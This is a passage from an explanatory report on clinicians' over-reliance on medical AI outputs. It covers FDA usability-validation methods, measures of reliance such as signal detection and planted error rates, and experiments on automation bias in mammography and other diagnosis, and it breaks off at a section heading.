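After the last patient, the moderator asks the physician some knowledge questions and then interviews her about what happened. Her answers, the interview and the observers' notes give the company three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example from the ECG test | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | "What does 'condition suspected' tell you about a patient?" | Whether she understood the instructions | She may not apply what she knows |
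| Observed action | She prescribes a beta blocker without opening the ultrasound report | What she did with a wrong output | It does not reveal her reasons |
| Interview | "Please tell me about the prescription. How did that happen?" | Possible reasons for the error | She may misremember or not know |

Suppose one of the physicians, Dr. Adams, sees the man with asthma. She reads "condition suspected", notices that his blood pressure is slightly high, and prescribes a beta blocker while she arranges an ultrasound. An hour later, the moderator asks whether the program's result is a diagnosis. "No," she says, "it's only a screening aid, and you have to confirm it." Her answer is correct, and she ordered a test to confirm the finding, but she also started treatment based on a false positive that the record already contradicted.

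The question failed to detect this because it was about the product in general, not this patient. A yes-or-no question also makes the right answer easy to guess, which is one reason FDA recommends open, neutral questions. FDA reserves knowledge questions for things a moderator can't readily observe, such as whether users know not to operate a device in an oxygen-rich room. Observers can see whether someone follows a wrong output, so a company has little reason to rely on questions alone.

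*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) provides experimental evidence of the same gap between attitude and action. In the study, 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, each read 21 short written cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it on a seven-point scale. After adjustment for other factors, they rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the correct ones, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%).

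A company that had collected only the ratings could have concluded that clinicians recognized bad advice. However, the 50% does not measure over-reliance alone. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses and treatment plans, and some may have lacked the knowledge to spot the error. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not check their credentials. The high acceptance rate is still notable because participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, which gave them plenty of warning that the system was often wrong.

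Observation can also miss over-reliance, as the scenario with the 16-year-old football player shows. A physician who refers the player because of her father's illness passes, even if the physician did not notice that the program does not cover teenagers. The same physician might have relied on the result for a teenager with no family history. The moderator can find this out in the interview by asking what the physician made of the program's output. When the interview and the observation conflict, the company should keep both on record. For example, Dr. Adams may sincerely say that she looked for earlier tests when the computer log shows that she never opened the report.

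### Tracing errors and judging the remaining risk

Suppose all 15 physicians in the invented test answer the knowledge questions correctly and handle "unable to analyze" properly, but three prescribe a beta blocker for the man with asthma, one sends the runner home, and five sign the football player's form.

The company now looks for the cause of each error. Two of the three physicians who prescribed the beta blocker never found the ultrasound report, which was two menus away. The third read it but believed the program could detect the disease before an ultrasound could. All five who signed the form had forgotten the age limit, which appeared only in the manual. The physician who sent the runner home said the program "sees things in the tracing that I can't".

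The causes need different remedies. The company can display the latest ultrasound result beside the flag, which should help the two who missed it but may not help the third. It can block the program from analyzing anyone under 22, so that physicians no longer have to remember the age limit. For the runner, it could replace "condition not likely" with a message that a normal result does not rule out the condition in a patient who has fainted. This remedy is the least certain to work, because it is only a warning and the runner already had obvious symptoms.

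Before blaming the program for the runner's discharge, the company should consider whether the physician would have sent him home without it. A validation test usually can't show this because every participant uses the product. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that compared visits with and without visible AI suggestions. If physicians give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI more often when they can see its suggestion, the suggestion is probably influencing them. A company could run a small comparison like this with its most worrying scenarios.

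The cause may also lie in the algorithm. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a real warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. FDA's first listed remedy is to reduce the false alarms. Likewise, if physicians ignored the ECG program's correct finding after a run of false positives, redesigning the screen would not fully solve the problem.

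FDA does not accept a company's promise to improve the manual or add training unless it has data showing that the change works. The company therefore has to test the new version, though it can limit the test to the tasks the changes affect. New participants would be best, since the original 15 now know about the ultrasound report.

If errors persist, the company has to explain why it cannot practicably reduce them further and why the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. FDA gives the example of people who skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but told the interviewers, "that's just not how I do it". FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because further changes to the interface would probably not help.

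A manufacturer might make the same argument about over-reliance, since the physicians had also read and understood the instructions. But the people who skipped the wipe did so deliberately, whereas Dr. Adams thought she was treating her patient properly. Moving the ultrasound report might well have changed her decision. The manufacturer should try changes like this before calling over-reliance unavoidable.

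### What 15 participants can show

A test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of exposing an error that 10% of users would make, assuming that participants act independently and each sees the relevant case once.

When nobody makes an error, the calculation can be reversed to give an upper bound on the error rate. For an error rate p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 18% for 15 people, as given earlier, and about 6% for 50.

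| Participants | Chance of seeing an error that 10% make | Chance of seeing an error that 1% make | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 3.0% |

All 15 physicians in the invented test handled "unable to analyze" correctly, but the true failure rate could still be almost one in five. The estimate for the man with asthma is even less precise. Three of the 15 physicians made an error, which is 20%, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 48%. If the company required at least 90% of physicians to reject a false positive, it would need 29 participants with no failures to show this with 95% confidence.

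Showing each physician more patients helps less than it seems to. If fifteen physicians each see four false positives, their 60 decisions contain less information than decisions by 60 different physicians, because a physician who trusts the program too much may get all four wrong.

FDA bases its minimum of 15 partly on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who tested software with 60 people and then drew smaller samples from their results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. These figures are not comparable to the calculations above, because they are shares of the problems Faulkner already knew about. An error that none of her 60 participants made would not count as missed. Her study also did not measure how often physicians accept a convincing false positive. FDA cautions that people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem, and describes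 validation testing as mainly qualitative.

A failure during the test is stronger evidence than a test in which nobody fails. Physicians have every reason to be careful while an observer watches them, so if three still prescribe the wrong drug, the company has found a real problem unless the test itself misled them. If nobody does, the company has learned that physicians can reject this false positive under good conditions. It still knows little about how they would respond at the end of a long day, or after using the program for a year and rarely seeing it fail.

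A simulated-use study cannot test several risks in the guide by Mathias and colleagues because they develop slowly. People lose skills over months or years, and they usually extend a product to new kinds of patients little by little. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticizes usability standards for concentrating on laboratory settings. FDA allows human factors testing during actual use, including as part of a clinical study, when a simulation is inadequate. For complex AI products, its draft guidance suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. The patients are more realistic than in a simulation, but participants usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. Researchers also cannot deliberately give a real patient's doctor a dangerous false result, so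 they may have to wait a long time for errors that they could include in a simulation from the start.

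## How experiments measure reliance

To measure the AI's influence, researchers need to know what readers (the clinicians interpreting the cases) would have decided without it. A validation test usually cannot show this. Some researchers ask each reader for an answer before showing the AI output, and others compare readings made with and without the AI. The choice of method affects which measures of reliance they can calculate.

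### When readers see the AI output

In an answer-first design, a radiologist reads a mammogram and records her decision, then sees the AI output and may revise her decision. Comparing her two answers shows whether she changed her decision after seeing the output. In a concurrent design, she sees the output from the start, as she would with MammoScreen 4, and gives a single answer. If that answer agrees with a false mark, researchers can't tell whether the mark persuaded her or she would have suspected the same spot without it.

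Most researchers use the answer-first design. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, mostly outside medicine, and found it in 20 of them. Four experiments used a concurrent design, some in addition to the answer-first design.

Answering first, however, can change how people use the advice. The radiologist has already searched the whole image, and she may be reluctant to abandon a decision she has just recorded. An answer-first experiment could therefore underestimate over-reliance on a product that displays its marks immediately. There is little evidence on this. Fogliato and colleagues tried both designs with lay people who predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and saw no clear difference in accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data and questioned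 that conclusion, because the best achievable performance differed between the two groups.

### The same readers or separate groups

A concurrent experiment needs a separate set of unaided readings for comparison, either from the same readers on another occasion or from different readers.

Testing the same readers with and without AI removes differences in skill, but their ratings may also change because they remember the case, have had more practice, or reconsider a borderline image. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents assess 223 breasts without AI and again four weeks later with it. The residents changed their rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. However, they could see their original ratings during the second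 session, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the AI's effect from that of a second look. A group that reread the images without AI would have made this possible. Having half the residents start with AI would also have helped, because practice would then not always favor the aided reading.

When separate groups read the cases with and without AI output, nobody sees the same case twice, but researchers cannot observe any individual changing her mind. They have to infer such changes from the difference between the groups. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this case by case for several older experiments. Suppose 40% of unaided readers disagree with the AI about a mammogram, but only 25% of readers who see its output do. The output seems to have changed the minds of 15 of every 40 readers who would have disagreed, or 37.5%. This is a net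 figure, so if the output also moved some readers away from the AI's answer, the true number who switched to it is higher.

### Real errors and planted errors

An experiment can use mistakes that an AI system really made or mistakes that the researchers planted. Real mistakes resemble those that users will encounter, including the misleading details that accompany them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested radiographers and students with a program that looks for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The program displayed 99.3% confidence in one of its wrong diagnoses.

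Real mistakes are hard to use in experiments because a good program makes few of them. At an error rate of 5%, an experiment with 100 cases would contain only five mistakes. Rainey and colleagues had many because their program, which had done well in laboratory tests, was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations they used. Real mistakes may also cluster in images that people find unusually hard or unusually easy, whatever advice they receive.

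Planting errors solves both problems. Researchers can choose how many to include, and they can show all readers the same mammogram, with a correct output for half of them and a wrong output for the other half. If the two halves differ in accuracy, the images cannot be the reason. But a planted error may be less convincing than a real one, as with the extreme drug doses in Festor's experiment. Researchers also have to decide how often the AI should be wrong, and this can determine whether the AI appears to help or harm.

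### Counting changed answers

In a hypothetical answer-first experiment, radiologists make 1,000 decisions about whether to recall a woman for more imaging. The AI is wrong in 200 of these readings. The radiologists' first answers, given without AI, are right 75% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong.

In 150 readings the radiologist is right at first and the AI is wrong. The radiologists give up their correct answer in 45 of these. In another 200 readings the radiologist is wrong at first and the AI is right. The radiologists correct themselves in 120 of these and keep their mistake in 80. The two main measures are:

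Over-reliance = (correct first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer) / (correct first answers when the AI is wrong) = 45 / 150 = 30%

Under-reliance = (wrong first answers kept against correct advice) / (wrong first answers when the AI is right) = 80 / 200 = 40%

Some researchers instead report how often people respond correctly to advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) give two such rates in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct initial answers that people kept after wrong advice, was 70%. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong initial answers that people corrected after good advice, was 60%.

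This definition of over-reliance is narrower than following the AI when it is wrong. In 50 of the 1,000 readings, both the radiologist and the AI were wrong from the start. Counting every wrong output that the radiologist ended up agreeing with would include those 50, giving 95 out of 200, or 47.5%. This broader figure measures how often a wrong output ends in a wrong decision, rather than how often it changed a correct one. The 50% acceptance rate that Choudhury and colleagues found is also a broader figure, because their clinicians gave no answer before seeing the recommendation.

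Casolin and colleagues also describe a measure by Cabitza and colleagues called "automation bias", an odds ratio that compares the correct answers people abandon with those they keep. It exceeds 1 only if people abandon more than they keep. In the invented experiment it is about 0.40, even though the radiologists gave up nearly a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. A value below 1 therefore does not rule out automation bias.

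### Why agreement does not measure reliance

The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's. In the invented experiment, it matches in 81.5% of readings. But the radiologists' first answers, given before they see the AI's output, match in 65% of readings because both the radiologists and the AI are usually right.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, raises a similar objection to counting only how often people follow correct advice, and calls the problem an overlap of decisions. The radiologists' final answers match 720 of the AI's 800 correct outputs, or 90%, but this rate overstates their use of good advice because they had needed no advice in 600 of those readings.

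*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds the "switch fraction", which measures how often people adopt the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. This excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, but it doesn't measure whether switching was a good idea. Each group in the table below disagrees with the AI 350 times and switches 165 times.

| Group | Adopts wrong advice (150 chances) | Adopts correct advice (200 chances) | Final agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
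|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective radiologists | 0 | 165 | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Radiologists in the example | 45 | 120 | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Badly misled radiologists | 150 | 15 | 81.5% | 61.5% |

All three groups agree with the AI equally often and have the same switch fraction (47%). But one group never gives up a correct answer, while another gives up every correct answer that the AI contradicts. A company that reported only how often radiologists agreed with its product could not tell these groups apart.

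### Sensitivity and criterion

Over-reliance and under-reliance tend to move in opposite directions. If radiologists become more willing to accept advice of any kind, they will correct more of their own errors but also adopt more of the AI's errors. To find out whether people have become better at judging the advice, researchers can use signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice separately from how readily they accept it.

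Berger and colleagues apply it to cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion to its position on a standard normal curve, then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. A positive c means the person generally tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it. The radiologists in the invented example have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78, and c is about 0.14. They can tell good advice from bad to some extent and lean slightly toward rejecting it.

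Now suppose that a redesigned screen raises the radiologists' hit rate to 70% and their false alarm rate to 40%. Under-reliance has fallen from 40% to 30%, so the manufacturer might advertise that radiologists use the AI better. But d′ is still about 0.78. Only c has changed, to about −0.14, because the radiologists now accept more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on AI explanations. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

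The formulas assume that the evidence for correct and for wrong advice follows normal curves of equal width. They also fail when a reader accepts all or none of either kind of advice, because z is then infinite. This happens easily if each radiologist sees only two or three wrong outputs, so researchers have to adjust the rates or pool data across readers.

Guo and colleagues make a similar separation but measure how much each problem worsens people's results. They compare those results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and knows from the details of the case which is more likely to be right. Part of the shortfall comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too seldom, and the rest from accepting it in the wrong cases. They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law school admission questions with AI help and suspected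 over-reliance. Participants did accept the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this worsened their results only slightly. Accepting its answers to the wrong questions had a much larger effect, so a general warning to be skeptical would probably not have helped much.

Researchers also use signal detection theory to study the original task of telling disease from its absence. In this analysis, a mark on a mammogram should affect the radiologist's criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that when a system gives one of two outputs, the best strategy is to use a different criterion for each. In the earlier screening example, about one in 19 flagged women has cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of the others, so it makes sense to recall a flagged woman on weaker evidence from the images. A radiologist who does so may be using the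 program well. Researchers need to show that she gives the flag too much weight before they call her behavior automation bias.

### How the planted error rate changes the result

Overall accuracy depends on the readers' behavior and on how often the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues combine them by adding up the three ways to reach a correct final answer. If p is the reader's accuracy alone and e is the AI's error rate, then:

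Accuracy with AI = p(1 − e) + p·e·(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − e)·H

These terms cover the cases in which the AI and the reader are both right, the reader keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice, and the reader corrects their own error by accepting correct advice. The formula assumes that the AI and the reader make errors independently and that readers never change an answer the AI agrees with.

For the invented radiologists, with an AI that errs in 20% of cases, the terms add up to 82.5% (0.60 + 0.105 + 0.12). If the researchers plant errors in half the cases, the sum falls to 71.25% (0.375 + 0.2625 + 0.075).

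| Measure | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 30% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81.5% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy without AI | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with AI | 82.5% | 71.25% |

The radiologists respond to advice in the same way in both columns, but the AI raises their accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in one experiment and lowers it by 3.75 in the other. At an AI error rate of 40%, their accuracy would not change. The AI would have improved it at the rate Festor's team chose (two wrong recommendations in six) and reduced it at Choudhury's (11 in 21).

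A headline like "AI made doctors less accurate" can therefore reflect the researchers' choice of cases. It is better to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, then use the formula to estimate accuracy at the AI error rate expected in practice. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the hypothetical radiologists would be right about 88% of the time.

That estimate depends on radiologists behaving the same way in the clinic as in the experiment. Radiologists who see the AI fail in every second case may learn to distrust it and reject more of its advice than they would in a clinic where it rarely fails. The independence assumption can also fail, since the AI and the reader may tend to err on the same images.

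### The baseline problem

Researchers often present the effect of wrong advice by comparing readers' accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. The invented radiologists are right in 90% of cases with correct advice and 52.5% with wrong advice. This difference of 37.5 percentage points does not by itself show how much wrong advice lowered their accuracy.

Participants were right 75% of the time without advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 22.5 points, to 52.5%, and correct advice raised it by 15 points, to 90%. The 37.5-point gap between the two conditions therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Separating these effects requires the unaided figure, because the gap would be the same if participants had scored 52.5% without advice, wrong advice had done no harm, and correct advice had raised their accuracy to 90%.

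Using the AI's real errors also complicates measurement, because unaided accuracy may differ between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Rainey and colleagues found a large difference.

| AI diagnosis | Accuracy before AI feedback | Accuracy after AI diagnosis | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

Before seeing the AI diagnosis, participants were 13 points more accurate on the examinations that the program got wrong than on the others. After seeing it, their accuracy fell on those examinations and rose on the others, leaving a gap of about five points. Looking only at this final gap would understate the AI's apparent effect, because the starting difference hid most of it. In an experiment where the AI fails on images that people also find hard, the starting difference would exaggerate the effect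 instead.

The changes in the table are uncertain. Participants first judged single images but responded to the AI diagnosis after seeing the whole examination, so some of the improvement may come from having more to look at. The change was also statistically significant only for the correct diagnoses. A better baseline would use the same images and the same question, with the AI output as the only difference.

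### What a change of answer leaves out

All these measures record only whether a decision changed, so they miss cases where AI output makes a reader more or less confident in the same answer. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents changed their confidence without changing the BI-RADS category in 14.6% of readings, more often than they changed the category. In 271 of these 325 readings, they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their initial judgment. Such changes could matter to patients, since a resident who feels surer that a lump is harmless may be less inclined to ask a colleague. As with the changed categories, some of these changes in confidence may come from the second look.

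Asking for a probability can reveal shifts that a yes-or-no answer might miss. If a radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, she has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice. They still need the correct diagnosis to judge whether she was right to move.

Failed analyses can distort these measures too. One of the experiments Berger and colleagues reanalyzed used an AI system for colonoscopy that could return "undefined" instead of a diagnosis. Following the original researchers, they counted that output as an incorrect diagnosis. This makes sense for calculating the system's accuracy but is misleading for measuring reliance, because a physician who sees "undefined" and keeps her own correct diagnosis counts as having resisted wrong advice. An experiment that includes failed analyses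 should score them separately, according to what the physician does next.

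## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Clinicians often follow AI output that is wrong. Experiments have found this among radiologists, hospital physicians and trainees, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. The best-known experiment found an accuracy gap of 60 percentage points but had no unaided condition for comparison. Where researchers measured unaided performance, wrong output lowered accuracy by about 5 to 32 points.

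Most of the researchers planted the errors or picked cases that the software got wrong. Their results therefore show how clinicians respond to wrong outputs, not how often a product is wrong.

### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but which the researchers had supplied. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

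Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared reading with AI to reading without it. Nobody knows what the radiologists would have scored without suggestions, so the 60-point gap, often described as a fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%, has the baseline problem described earlier.

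If the inexperienced group would have rated half the mammograms correctly without suggestions, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 10 points and correct ones raised it by 50. The lower baseline is plausible because these radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months and rated their own skill at a median of 2 out of 10.

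Wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm, though. With the five usual BI-RADS categories, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists did no better than that. They probably scored so low because the suggestions pulled them toward the wrong category. Alternatively, the 12 mammograms may have been unusually difficult. Each radiologist saw every image only once, so her scores with right and wrong suggestions come from different images.

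A wrong category also does not always lead to wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, groups the categories by what happens to the patient. Categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is a gray zone, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. A radiologist who accepts a 2 instead of a 1 makes an error the patient would never notice, but accepting a 2 instead of a 4 could leave a cancer untreated. Dratsch's percentages of correct ratings do not distinguish between these errors.

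The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. Skitka's students, in the flight simulation described earlier, underestimated their aid but still followed its wrong directives. People seem to over-rely on a system whether or not they overestimate it.

### A biased model, with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed patients without AI. They recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, and 457 of them completed at least one case. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged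 whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was responsible.

The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, and in three of these the model was systematically biased. A model is systematically biased if its errors follow a pattern, for example if it misjudges patients from one demographic group. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see an image explaining each prediction by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

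| Condition | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians performed clearly worse with the biased model than on their own. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians made more commission errors by diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

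Biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. If clinicians responded the same way regardless of how common biased predictions were, the AI without explanations would stop improving average accuracy once about one patient in five received a biased prediction (2.9 / 14.2).

The loss is still much smaller than the gap in Dratsch's experiment, partly because Jabbour's baseline separates harm from benefit. Jabbour's clinicians also had a history and laboratory results, and their accuracy is an average over three diagnoses per patient, some of which the biased model may have got right. The baseline is imperfect because the unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could have changed the later answers. But neither would easily explain why clinicians did so much worse with the biased model than with the standard one.

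The explanations were meant to expose the bias. When the model was biased, they showed that it had focused on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. Jabbour told MDedge that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Yet accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points higher with explanations than without (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The difference is not statistically significant, and the interval is compatible with either a moderate benefit or none.

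This may be partly because the participants did not know what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics. A clinician who sees a highlight in an odd place may conclude that the model has detected something she missed.

Other studies of highlighted images have also been disappointing. The radiographers and students tested by Rainey and colleagues became less accurate on X-rays with disease after seeing a heat map of the areas that had influenced the program, but before seeing its diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding highlights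 raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Written reasons may work better than highlighted areas on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a vignette study in which physicians who saw the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis were better able to catch errors. A physician can check a sentence such as "the fever suggests pneumonia" against the chart. A colored patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output, but not what the model inferred from it.

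### Physicians with AI training

Many of Jabbour's participants knew little about how AI fails, so training might have protected them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

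The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

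Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone differed by 18.3 points. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a reasonable alternative to the best diagnosis earned half marks, so these scores are not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

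The averages probably understate the effect of a single error. Three of the faulty group's recommendations were unchanged, so if both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three, at about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest could not have been misled by its errors.

The trial compared physicians who received faulty AI advice with physicians who received better AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Some accounts misstate this comparison. The newsletter AI-Rx describes the 14 points as a "reduction from AI exposure" and calls the physicians with faulty advice the "AI-assisted group", although both groups had AI assistance.

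The trial cannot show whether the faulty set of recommendations raised or lowered physicians' scores overall, because it does not establish how they would have scored on these cases without AI. If they would have scored 65%, the faulty group did 8 points better, because its three good recommendations helped more than its three bad ones hurt. If they would have scored 80%, the faulty group did 7 points worse.

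Even a small study can include a comparison group that works without AI. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which 22 physicians read 16 cases. Half the physicians received an AI program's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case, and half worked without it. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight cases, so researchers can compare the two groups separately on cases the program got right and cases it got wrong.

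In Qazi's trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors. The training may still have helped, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. A 2026 trial went on to test warning cues as a further safeguard.

The word "automation" in "automation bias" may be misleading. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others from a human expert. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. These studies may partly measure the ordinary difficulty of rejecting confident advice, whoever gives it. Distrust of computers is therefore less likely to solve the problem, although a program can give the same bad advice to thousands of clinicians.

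### When the software misses the disease

Clinicians in Qazi's trial could read the wrong advice, but with an omission error, a clinician has no particular claim to check. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues studied this problem in computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software for marking mammograms, and linked missing marks to missed cancers. By the time Dratsch's results appeared, several studies had shown that such software could impair radiologists' performance, according to Imaging Technology News (2023).

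A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham returned to the question in July 2026 with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted a set of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The analysis covered 60 cases, 40 of them with cancer. The product found the cancer in 26 of those 40 and missed it in 14. It also marked something suspicious in 14 of the 20 women without cancer and correctly left the other six unmarked.

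In the 14 cases where the product missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with AI on the same images.

Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers paused their gaze on fewer points (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences are statistically significant but very small compared with the loss in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. A reminder to search the whole image would not help a reader who had already done so.

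Everyone read without AI first, which leaves some doubt about whether the AI caused the readers to find fewer cancers. If they had become less inclined to recall women by the second session, they would have found fewer cancers even if the AI had no influence. They would also have raised fewer false alarms, and they did. But Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests the AI affected them, rather than a general change of habit.

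Chen's team also used far more cancers that the AI had missed than a radiologist would see in screening. In the earlier screening example, the program misses six of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women. With the sensitivities from this study, radiologists would find about four of those six without AI and two with it. They would therefore miss about two more of these cancers per 10,000 women when using the program, but it could easily make up for that if it helped them with the 54 cancers it does mark. Screening could then improve overall despite the large loss on cancers the program misses, although the two women whose cancers went undetected would be worse off.

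Software can also lead to an omission by explicitly indicating that nothing needs follow-up. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ADIS, a program that underlines behaviors in a child's medical record that may indicate autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees reviewed four real cases, two with the program and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an evaluation. For a child called River in the study, ADIS wrongly suggested no autism.

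The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in River's notes stating that River had autism. Even so, four of the six participants who saw the program's suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who reviewed River without the program. The program may therefore have changed one decision or none, so this case is weak evidence that people trust software over the record in front of them.

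### Wrong output that did little harm

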